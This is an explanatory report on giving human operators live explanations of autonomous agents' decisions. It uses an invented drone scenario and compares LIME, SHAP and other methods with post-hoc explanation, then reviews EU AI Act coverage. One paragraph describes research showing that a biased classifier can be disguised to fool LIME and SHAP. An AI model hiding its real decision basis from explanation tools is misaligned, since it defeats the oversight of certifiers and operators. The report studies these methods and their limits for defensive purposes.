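# Explaining autonomous agents' decisions to operators in real time: requirements, methods and the contrast with post-hoc explanation

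## What is an explanation of an agent's decision, and who needs it?

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Some agents are machines, such as a drone that inspects power lines. Others are pure software, and many newer ones run on a large language model, a program that was trained on vast amounts of text and can both write and issue commands to other programs. The operator is the person who supervises or works with the agent while it runs and can intervene.

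An operator who may have to stop an agent needs to know what it is about to do, and often why. Explainable AI is the research field that studies how to supply such reasons. It became popular as machine learning spread, because learned models rarely show how they arrive at a result. People wanted such explanations before the field existed. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *IEEE P7001*, which describes a draft transparency standard from the engineers' association IEEE, that Terry Winograd's language program SHRDLU could answer "why did you do that?" in 1972.

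This report uses an invented example throughout, in which one operator supervises four inspection drones. Drone 3 announces that it will divert to another landing site and will commit to the diversion in 20 seconds. The operator can accept, veto or ask why, while the other three drones keep flying. A similar case in software is an agent about to change a live database while an engineer watches and can still stop it.

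### Terms

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, acknowledges that the field suffers from "a certain terminological inconsistency". Even "autonomous" has at least two meanings. ISO/IEC's general AI vocabulary (2022) defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals, which fits Drone 3 well enough. But it reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. By that test Drone 3 is only automated, because it picked a new place to land but did not change its mission.

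Most people use "autonomy" more loosely than this report does. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses it in a sense close to ours, measuring autonomy by how far developers design an agent to run without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable drone has little autonomy if its developers require it to get approval before every turn.

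Sources also differ in how they name and define the operator. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "end user" for the person at the controls, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller, and "user" for those who maintain the product. Feng and colleagues use "operator" for someone who does all the long-term planning and calls on the agent only for help, which is nearly the opposite of supervising four drones.

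The US standards institute NIST deliberately defines "explanation" broadly in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), as any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or the process behind it. A bare fault code would qualify. The report has separate requirements that the recipient can understand the explanation and that it is correct.

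Transparency is the availability of information about a system, its state and its limits, whether or not that information includes reasons. A map showing Drone 3's position, battery charge and planned route makes the drone more transparent without telling the operator why it wants to divert. Interpretability is how well a person can understand the basis of a decision, whether or not a message spells it out. Some systems are interpretable by design. For example, an engineer can read a short list of landing rules and work out what the drone will do. As ISO/IEC note in a draft of the 2025 specification, a model with millions of parameters usually can't be understood this way, even by someone with full access to it.

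Faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation gives the actual cause of a decision rather than just a plausible one, matters most for an operator's safety. Suppose that Drone 3's planner, the software that picks its route, decides to divert because its estimate of the remaining battery charge has dropped, but the operator's screen gives strong wind at the planned site as the reason. The wind is strong, and would have been enough to justify diverting. The operator checks a weather feed, sees the wind easing, and vetoes the diversion. Drone 3 then flies on towards a site that it may not have the charge to reach.

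The ISO/IEC draft specification distinguishes a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a "justification", which identifies causes that would be sufficient for it, whether or not they played any part. The battery estimate is the rationale for the diversion, and the wind is only a justification. Under the draft's definition, either one counts as an explanation if it is put into understandable form, so a system can meet the definition by giving reasons that had no effect on its decision.

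Phillips and colleagues are stricter. They call the property "explanation accuracy" and distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the decision was right. A faithful explanation of a bad decision can be very useful to an operator. For example, if Drone 3 reports that it is diverting because its battery is empty, an operator who knows that the battery sensor is faulty can easily veto the diversion.

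"Explainability", the word that most often turns up in rules and sales material, varies from one standards body to the next:

- The 2025 specification from ISO/IEC defines it as the property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The 2022 vocabulary is narrower. According to Orange's *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article from the French telecoms company, it concerns the important factors that influence a system's results, expressed so that humans can understand them.
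- In the IEEE draft, Winfield and colleagues explain, it is the part of transparency that non-experts can reach. Transparency in that draft already has to be honest and to include information relevant to the causes of an action, so the map of Drone 3's position and battery charge would fall short.
- NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, assigns a question to each term: transparency answers "what happened", explainability "how" and interpretability "why". An operator who asks Drone 3 "why?" is, on this scheme, asking for interpretability.
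- EASA define it as a capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, at a suitable level of detail and "with appropriate timing".

EASA's is the only one of these definitions that mentions time. A supplier could meet the ISO/IEC wording with a clear report on the morning after the flight, but the operator of Drone 3 has no use for a report that arrives after the 20 seconds are up. A claim that a product "is explainable" therefore means little until the buyer knows which definition the supplier is using.

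### Who wants an explanation, and what for

The operator needs enough information to decide whether to accept or veto the decision, and more than that may get in the way. According to EASA, end users in aviation want explanations to help them understand the system's actions, anticipate its behaviour and build trust. Some of this can happen before the flight. Winfield and colleagues suggest that people should be able to ask a robot hypothetical questions to learn how it will behave in different situations. Drone 3's operator could ask before take-off what the drone would do if the wind rose, and would then be less surprised by the diversion. Winfield and colleagues also write of calibrating confidence as well as building it. Trusting the drone too much leaves an operator no better placed than trusting it too little.

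A developer wants to repair or improve the software, which means connecting inputs with outputs, finding the conditions in which the model performs badly, and looking for bias in the data. The developer can spend a week on one odd decision and will welcome detail that an operator could not follow.

A certifier decides whether the drone may fly. This means judging the whole system, so a good explanation of one diversion is only partial evidence. According to Winfield and colleagues, the manufacturer provides, at a minimum, documents showing how it verified the system (checked that it was built correctly) and validated it (checked that it was the right system to build). A more demanding certifier may also want the source code, everything needed to repeat the tests and, if the system learns, the origin and make-up of its training data. More dangerous systems require more evidence, so a car's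 autopilot requires far more than a program that recommends music.

Now suppose the operator accepts the diversion and Drone 3 damages a parked car as it lands. An accident investigator has to reconstruct the events before and during the landing and, ideally, the drone's internal decision process. The drone has to record this information during the flight, which is why Winfield and colleagues regard an equivalent of the aircraft "black box" as essential in autonomous systems. Lawyers and expert witnesses then have to understand the investigator's findings.

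The car's owner never saw the operator's screen. Like anyone affected by an agent's decision, the owner wants to know why the incident happened and whether there are grounds for complaint. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes two kinds of explanation in *What goes into an explanation?*. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasoning behind a specific result, while a process-based one shows that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system. The distinction comes from data protection but also applies here. The owner needs an outcome-based explanation to learn why the drone came down there, and a process-based one to judge whether the company was careless. A passer-by near the landing site needs much less, perhaps only to know that the machine overhead is autonomous and whether it is recording.

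EASA groups the needs of people who work on a system before it enters service with those of people who analyse it afterwards, since both tend to want a very detailed view of its inner functioning. A complete log of sensor readings, with the planner's score for each possible landing site, could serve the developer, the certifier and the investigator. Giving the operator that log would satisfy a broad definition of explanation, but it would not help the operator decide in 20 seconds.

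### How much the person decides

What an explanation can achieve also depends on how designers divide the work between person and machine. Engineers have graded this division for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote operation of undersea vehicles. Four degrees are enough here. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, has a similar set, and EASA's AI levels cover much the same range, from assistance to unsupervised action.

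| Degree of involvement | What happens when Drone 3's software favours a diversion | What an explanation can still change |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides, with advice | The drone suggests a new site; the operator picks one and sends the command | The operator's choice of site |
| The person approves each action | The drone proposes the diversion and waits for a yes | Whether the operator says yes, and how long the drone has to wait |
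| The person supervises and can veto | The drone diverts after 20 seconds unless the operator stops it | Whether the operator steps in before the time runs out |
| The person is absent | The drone diverts | Nothing on this flight; perhaps the design of later ones |

The invented example belongs in the third row, which corresponds to the sixth of the ten levels listed in the summary of *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At this level, the human has a limited time in which to veto. A drone that waits for approval does nothing new while its operator is busy elsewhere, though it may use up charge. With a timed veto, the drone goes ahead unless the operator objects, so an operator who is still reading the explanation when the time runs out has, in effect, accepted the decision.

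Newer schemes for software agents do not fit this case neatly. Feng and colleagues name five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, summarises the approver as someone who has to act only when the agent meets a blocker it cannot resolve alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* describes an approver who approves actions in specified risky situations, and an observer who can only monitor. Drone 3's operator falls somewhere between approver and observer, because the drone has no blocker and will not wait for approval, but the operator can do more than watch.

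Moving a person from one row of the table to the next changes the kind of work they do as well as the amount. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) states that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can impose new demands for coordination. Someone flying a single drone by hand knows why it is turning because they chose to turn it, but someone watching four may learn of a turn only from a message and has to work out the reason from that.

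### Situation awareness

This operator has to rebuild what human factors researchers call situation awareness. The standard account is Mica Endsley's from 1995, which EASA adopts in its definitions. It divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their state in the near future.

For Drone 3, perception means noticing the message and noting the drone's position, its remaining charge and the two landing sites. Comprehension means understanding that the charge will probably not last to the planned site. Projection means predicting where the drone will be in a minute if the operator accepts, whether another drone is due at the same site, and what is likely to happen after a veto.

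An operator can fail at any of these levels. One who is busy with Drone 1 may miss the message altogether, in which case an alarm might help but a better reason in the message would not. Another may read it at once and still not know whether the diversion is sensible. The bare announcement tells this second operator where the drone will go and when, which gives them something to perceive and part of the projection, but not comprehension. A short, faithful reason can supply that, for instance that the estimated charge is too low for the planned site. Without one, the operator has to find and combine the battery reading, the distance and the wind within the same 20 seconds, with three other drones in the air.

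## How does explaining during operation differ from post-hoc explanation?

People often contrast explanation during operation with "post-hoc" explanation, but "post-hoc" has two meanings and only one of them concerns time.

In much of the research literature, "post-hoc" describes a kind of method. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for techniques that try to explain an already trained model without altering its internals, in contrast to models that are interpretable by design. In everyday speech, "post-hoc" means after the event, as when an investigator studies a crash. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in both senses, for methods that leave a model unmodified and for its own labels, which were added to agents' logs after the runs were over.

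A post-hoc method can run live. Drone 3 could choose a landing site with a trained model, apply a post-hoc method to that choice, and show the operator the result with 15 seconds left. Conversely, a planner might record its plan and reasons during the flight without a post-hoc method, and an investigator might read the record a week later.

Using separate terms for the timing of an explanation and the technique that produces it avoids confusion. A live explanation is available before, during or just after an action, while the operator can still use it. An after-the-event explanation comes once the operation is over. EASA makes much the same distinction between operational and post-operational explainability. "Post-hoc method" then refers only to the technique, so an objection to post-hoc methods does not necessarily apply to live explanation, though researchers developed most of the best-known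 methods without a deadline in mind.

### How the standard methods work

Suppose part of Drone 3's planner is a trained model that takes 20 inputs, such as the estimated charge, the wind speed and the distance to each site, and produces a score between 0 and 1 for diverting. The score is 0.9, and the drone announces a diversion. LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactuals each explain such a score differently.

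LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) stands in for the complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly near the case in hand. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It works as follows:

1. Describe the case in units that a person can follow. For text these are words, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels. For the drone they could be the 20 named inputs.
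2. Create thousands of variants of the case by switching off random selections of these units.
3. Run the original model on every variant and record its score.
4. Give each variant a weight that falls quickly as it gets further from the real case.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, with a limit on how many units it may use.

LIME picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g matches the original model f on the variants, π is the set of closeness weights, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The operator would see a few inputs with a number beside each, perhaps a large positive one for low charge and a smaller one for wind.

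Using LIME on a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) from 5,000 variants of the input, and around 10 minutes for one prediction of Google's Inception image network. Computers are faster now, but the time still depends on the number of variants and how long the model takes to process each one. The explanations can be very useful to developers. In one example, a classifier sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which come from the message headers.

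SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows from game theory. It treats the inputs as members of a team and the score as the team's winnings, and it divides the winnings by a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Each input's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could join the team:

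φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only those inputs are known. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

For example, suppose the score depends on two inputs, charge and wind. The expected score is 0.2 when neither is known, 0.8 with only the charge, 0.6 with only the wind and 0.9 with both. Learning the charge raises the expected score by 0.6 if it comes first and by 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.45. Learning the wind raises it by 0.4 or 0.1, so its share is 0.25. The two shares sum to 0.70, the difference between 0.2 and 0.9.

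Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive shares that satisfy both it and two other properties: an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model leaves that input's contribution the same or larger.

Such shares are easy to misread, however. In the example, wind makes up more than a third of the total, but the score with the charge alone is still 0.8, so the drone would probably divert even if the wind dropped. An operator who sees the wind easing might instead expect the case for diverting to weaken a good deal, because the shares, though correct, don't show the effect of a drop in wind, which is what the operator wants to know.

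Shapley values also take a lot of computation to calculate exactly. With 20 inputs there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets of inputs, or coalitions. At one millisecond per model call, evaluating them all takes about 17 minutes, and each further input doubles the time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, describes exact calculation as generally infeasible above 20 inputs. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP samples some of the coalitions and estimates the Shapley values by weighted regression. At the same speed, 2,000 sampled calls take 2 seconds.

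Even this can be optimistic, because most models can't run with inputs missing. The software fills each gap with values from other cases and averages the results. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, used 500 sampled coalitions and 100 background cases. That makes 50,000 calls, which would take 50 seconds at a millisecond each if they run one after another. Filling gaps as if the inputs were independent can also produce impossible flights, such as one with a full battery after an hour in the air.

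Saliency maps are mostly used for images, such as those from Drone 3's camera when it points at a landing site. The simplest kind computes the gradient, which is how much the network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the image. These methods need access to the network's internals but are fast. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, timed three gradient methods at between 18 and 63 milliseconds per image.

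*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's complaint that saliency maps explain nothing except "where the network is looking". If the map highlights a corner of the planned site, the operator still doesn't know whether the network found a person, a puddle or a shadow there.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. For example, Drone 3 would have kept to the planned site if its estimated charge had been 31% rather than 24%. To find this change, the software alters the inputs, reruns the model and keeps the smallest alteration that flips the decision. This suits an operator better than a list of shares because it gives a threshold to check against a battery reading. However, several small changes may flip the same decision, and which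 one counts as smallest depends on how the designer compares, say, a percentage point of charge with a metre per second of wind.

### Faster approximations

Researchers have sharply reduced the computation needed for Shapley values since 2017. FastSHAP does so with a second network, the explainer, which takes the same case as the original model and returns all the shares in one pass. Jethani and colleagues train it without correct Shapley values, which would be very slow to compute in the large numbers needed. At each training step they draw a random case and a random coalition, run the model on that coalition, and adjust the explainer so that its shares for those inputs add up more closely to the change in score. True Shapley values minimize this error over all coalitions, suitably weighted, so the explainer's shares approach them.

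On two sets of images, FastSHAP took about 2.4 milliseconds per image, while Kernel SHAP took 27 and 65 seconds. FastSHAP first needed one-off training, which took about eleven and a half hours for one set and two and a half for the other. On three sets of tabular data, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model calls to match FastSHAP's accuracy, which would take at most 2 seconds at the drone's assumed speed. A learned explainer therefore saves Drone 3's operator a second or two on the 20 numerical inputs. It saves much more on the landing camera, where Kernel SHAP would miss the deadline at the measured speeds. A supplier that updates the landing model also has to retrain the explainer, because otherwise the operator will get explanations of the old model.

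Later work extends the idea. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) presents a learned explainer for text classifiers that answers within 50 milliseconds, 400 to 600 times faster than Kernel SHAP with 2,000 samples, and transfers to text from other domains. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) applies the idea to neural operators, which are networks that work on whole functions and are unrelated to human operators. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closest to the drone case because it trains explainers for agents that learned to act by trial and error. Its method originally required two learned approximations, one built on the other. Replacing the lower one with single random samples halved the total training time and stopped its errors from spreading to the upper one.

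Other researchers have improved the sampling itself. *Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) gives an algorithm that, for a fixed level of error, needs model calls in proportion to the number of inputs, instead of twice as many for each added input. Halving the permitted error still takes four times as many calls. *ShapleyOG* (2026) estimates the shares adaptively, using a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical model) and the coalitions it has already tried.

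For a model the size of Drone 3's, computing time is no longer a good reason to delay such an explanation until after the flight.

### What speed does not fix

LIME, SHAP and saliency maps produce attributions, which divide one output of one model among its inputs. The operator wants to know about an action, and the reasons for an action are spread over more than one output. Drone 3 has a goal (finish the inspection and land with some charge in reserve), a plan for reaching it, alternatives that the planner evaluated and rejected, and a prediction of how much charge will remain at each site. None of these need appear among the 20 inputs. An operator told only that low charge contributed 0.45 to a score still doesn't know that the planner also evaluated returning to base, or why it rejected that option.

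Chaduvula and colleagues formally distinguish a conventional predictor, which maps one input to one output, from an agent, which produces a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and observations in which each step depends on those before it. Explaining an agent's decision therefore means explaining why it took this action now rather than the others available, instead of which inputs mattered. They think LIME or SHAP can still help at a single step, but only alongside a list of the available actions, the state that shaped the choice, and a way to combine explanations of single steps into an account of the whole run.

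One experiment first tested whether explanations of ordinary classifiers, which sorted job adverts into IT and non-IT, stayed the same when the input changed slightly. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a simple model and 0.61 for a small neural network, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The second part used logs of a language-model agent handling 50 airline customer-service tasks. Another language model read each log and marked whether the agent had broken any of six behavioural rules, such as keeping an accurate record of the situation. Bad record-keeping appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones.

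To compare the two approaches, they trained a small model to predict success from these six marks and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked the rules sensibly by overall importance but, unlike the marked-up logs, could not show which mistake had caused a particular run to fail.

This is weaker evidence against attribution than it may seem, because SHAP was used to explain a model that predicted the agent's success, not the agent's own choices. The marked-up logs were also post-hoc explanations, so the experiment doesn't show that reading logs would help anyone while an agent is running. It does illustrate that a correct ranking of general causes can leave a specific failure unexplained. Methods built for agents instead start from goals, plans and alternatives.

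### When attributions mislead

Even for a single output, different methods often give different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation tools, and 21 of them had encountered such disagreements. One described two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing the loan.

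The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. One measure was rank agreement, the share of the most important inputs that two methods place in the same position. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words, which means about one word or none in the same position. A model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend had only seven inputs, but 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked them in opposite directions. On images, agreement depended on the unit being scored: LIME and Kernel SHAP correlated at 0.90 when both scored patches, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, correlated at 0.001.

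Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, the practitioners either used a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. They had no time limit. An operator with 20 seconds will see the output of only one method, which someone else chose months before, with nothing to indicate that another method would have ranked wind above charge.

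*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) argues that explanation methods diverge because they don't all measure the same idea of importance, so they are not really rivals. LIME, for example, approximates how the model behaves near this case, while SHAP compares this case with a background of others. The argument seems right, but it only helps an operator who knows which idea the screen is using. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that different explanation methods agree more. Agreement would make the screen less confusing, though two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

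Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a classifier deciding purely on race or gender could be disguised so that this feature was not ranked as the most important in 91–100% of LIME explanations and 67–100% of SHAP explanations, depending on the dataset and the version of the disguise. This danger is greater for a certifier than for an operator, since a supplier seeking approval has a motive to make a bad model look good.

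A mathematical result from Bilodeau and colleagues goes further because it doesn't assume bad intentions. It concerns what a person can infer from an attribution about how a model would respond to a change. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs sum to the difference between the score being explained and the average background score. It is linear if, when inputs act separately, each gets the share it would get alone.

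Suppose the operator wants to know whether more wind would raise or lower the score for diverting, and knows only that wind's share is 0.25. Any rule for answering has two success rates, one for models in which the score rises and one for models in which it falls. Tossing a coin makes both rates 50%. By the theorem, the two rates cannot add up to more than 100% in the worst case over a sufficiently rich class of models, so no rule is reliably better than tossing a coin.

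The proof is by construction. Completeness ties the shares to the model's behaviour on background cases that may be far from the present one. Adjusting the model only on those distant cases can produce any share without changing its behaviour near the present case. Wind's share can therefore be 0.25 both in a version of Drone 3's model where more wind raises the score and in a version where more wind lowers it.

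The result assumes that the background includes cases outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of models is flexible enough to behave this way, as neural networks of moderate size are. It does not hold for linear models. Training might not produce the problematic models in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular data but no better on images.

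*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs, such as a drone's battery voltage and estimated charge, can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because several models can perform about equally well while relying on different inputs. After a routine retraining, Drone 3 might fly exactly as before while its explanations switch from "charge" to "voltage", and the operator could easily mistake this for a change in behaviour.

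Bilodeau and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to define the question and answer it by querying the model directly. In their example, testing whether a model is sensitive to any of 10 inputs takes roughly 20,000 calls to catch over 90% of sensitive models with no false alarms. At a millisecond per call, that takes 20 seconds, which is the operator's entire window. A narrower question, such as whether the model would still favour diverting if the wind fell to 5 metres per second, takes a single call, and the answer is exact for that model.

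#### The case for approximate explanations

Rudin objects that a completely faithful post-hoc explanation would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Hatherley and colleagues accept that these explanations are approximations but deny that this makes them useless. People rely on doctors' explanations even though these often don't match how the doctors reached their judgements, and scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false.

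They also cite two studies. In one, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw saliency masks than when they saw only the system's output. They were also more likely to follow correct advice and overrule wrong advice. In the other, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a related case for post-hoc explanation in science, where researchers want to understand the phenomenon as well as the model.

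Better predictions of a model's output are compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which concerns what an attribution guarantees across all models in a rich class. A particular model may still be simple enough for attributions to be a good guide. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that post-hoc methods can succeed but are not guaranteed to, because ordinary training rewards a model for predicting well, not for being easy to explain.

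Approximate explanations are also easier to defend when users can check them, as in the medical examples. A radiologist who doubts a saliency mask can look at the X-ray again, whereas Drone 3's operator may have no independent view of the battery and little time to find one. The case for approximate explanations is therefore weaker during a flight than in a clinic, and experiments with operators are needed to determine how much weaker.

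### A budget for 20 seconds

The operator's limited time matters as much as the quality of the explanation method. The figures in the following example are assumed, and a real control room would have to measure its own.

Say the operator takes 8 seconds to notice the message, turn away from Drone 1 and recall what Drone 3 was doing. Deciding and pressing a button takes 4 seconds, and generating the text takes the software 2. This leaves 20 − 8 − 4 − 2 = 6 seconds for reading. At 4 words a second, the operator can read 24 words, such as these:

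> The agent is diverting to site B because its predicted charge on arrival at site A is 3%, below the 10% needed. Its predicted charge on arrival at site B is 14%. It cannot reach base.

The message names the action, the reason, the predicted result at both sites and one rejected alternative. A full SHAP explanation of the same decision, with one word and one number for each of 20 inputs, would be 40 words long and take 10 seconds to read. The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically look at the top 5 to 10 inputs. Listing those would take 10 to 20 words, which would fit but leave almost no room to say what happens next.

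In this example, directing the operator's attention to the right drone sooner gains more time than any improvement in the explanation software, which can save 2 seconds at most. If the software has to run Kernel SHAP for 2 seconds before it writes the text, the operator has 4 seconds to read it, enough for 16 words. If the software prepares the text before announcing the diversion, the operator has 8 seconds, enough for 32 words. If the operator was already watching Drone 3 and needs 3 seconds to switch attention instead of 8, there are 11 seconds, enough for 44 words.

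Asking questions also takes time. Suppose the operator skips the message and asks "why not site A?" If asking takes 3 seconds and generating the answer takes 2, one second remains to read it, which is enough for four words. A live explanation therefore has to anticipate the most likely question, because there will rarely be time for a second one. If the drone could safely hover for another minute, the operator would have time to ask and read the answer.

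### The two tasks compared

The same diversion can require a live explanation for the operator and, if the landing goes wrong, a post-hoc one for an investigator.

| | Live explanation | After-the-event explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help the operator decide whether to veto | Establish the cause, repair the software, settle responsibility |
| Timing | Inside the 20 seconds, with the outcome unknown | Days or months later, with the outcome known |
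| Content | The next action, the main reason, the best alternative and the predicted results | Sensor logs, the model version, the planner's scores and tests on many variants |
| Dialogue | One short question at most | Many rounds, with new tests and several experts |
| Cost of error | A wrong veto or a wrong acceptance, often irreversible | A wrong repair or misplaced blame, which new evidence can correct |

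The timing of an explanation affects its content. An investigator can compare the charge that Drone 3 predicted with the charge it had when it landed. The operator has only the prediction, so a live explanation that omits it leaves out what the decision depends on. The investigator also has time for methods that the operator cannot use. A week is ample time to make twenty thousand model calls, or to run six attribution methods and see where they disagree.

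Errors in live and post-hoc explanations differ in both kind and consequences. For an operator supervising four drones, a live explanation of one drone's decision can be entirely faithful and still do harm if it arrives too late to act on, because it draws the operator's attention from the other three. A post-hoc explanation can arrive a day later than planned without causing this kind of harm.

Both kinds of explanation can draw on the same record. If the planner records its goal, alternatives and predictions during the flight, the software can cut that record down to 24 words for the operator and keep the full version for the investigator. It should also save the 24 words and the time they appeared. Someone who later applies a better explanation method to the same decision may learn why Drone 3 diverted, but they need to know what was on the screen to judge whether the operator was right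 to accept the diversion.

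## What does the EU AI Act require?

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, one reason for the law is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision or took a particular action. The Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for people to interpret their output, and to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. It does not expressly give the operator of an autonomous agent a right to be told why the agent made a decision. It also sets no deadline for providing information, and scholars disagree about whether providers must supply methods for explaining individual outputs.

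Most of the duties fall on the provider and the deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. If an electricity company buys Drone 3, the manufacturer is the provider and the company is the deployer. In this report, the operator is the employee at the screen, whom the Act describes as a natural person with the task of human oversight. The Act uses "operator" differently, for businesses in the supply chain, including the provider and the deployer.

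### Which agents the rules cover

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents, but calls the Commission's thinking "only preliminary". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) also concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones. Articles 13 and 14, on transparency and oversight, apply only to high-risk systems.

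A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that is covered by an EU law listed in the Act's Annex I and requires third-party assessment. Or its provider may intend it for a use listed in Annex III, which has eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

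An agent's intended purpose therefore matters more than its technology. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into nine practical categories, most of which share a design built around a language model. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes is subject only to the lighter duties of Article 50, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI system. Coding agents, marketing agents and personal assistants are usually subject only to these lighter duties too.

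Articles 13 and 14 will therefore often not protect an engineer who watches an agent prepare to change a live database, however much damage the change could do. They would apply if the provider intended the agent as a safety component in running a water supply, for example, because the Act lists that use as high-risk.

Articles 13 and 14 probably do not apply directly to Drone 3 unless its provider intends it as a safety component of the electricity supply. Civil aviation law is in a section of Annex I to which most of the Act, including these two articles, does not apply directly. Lawmakers must take the articles into account when they write aviation rules, which also have their own requirements. The articles are still a useful standard for assessing Drone 3.

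In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidance on where the boundaries lie. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and they deal only with classification. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements. Several points in the draft matter for agents:

- A provider that markets an agent for almost any purpose, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, will have a high-risk system. A line in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes such uses.
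- Splitting a task among several agents does not avoid the rules. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the draft treats linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose together as one system.
- Putting a person in charge does not avoid them either. Mondaq's summary explains that human involvement leaves the purpose of a system unchanged, so an agent that waits for approval before every action can still be high-risk.
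- A system can be a safety component because of what happens when it fails. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Its provider may think of it as an energy saver, but a failure could cause carbon monoxide poisoning or an explosion. Most smart-home devices, whose failure would mean discomfort or a higher bill, fall outside.

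The Act also exempts some systems in the listed areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. An agent that just sorts incoming documents into categories might qualify.

A company can become a provider without meaning to. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) points out that a company that builds a CV-sifting agent with a general-purpose tool can take on the provider's duties, including the technical documentation and the conformity assessment. It then has to provide the transparency it would otherwise have expected from its supplier.

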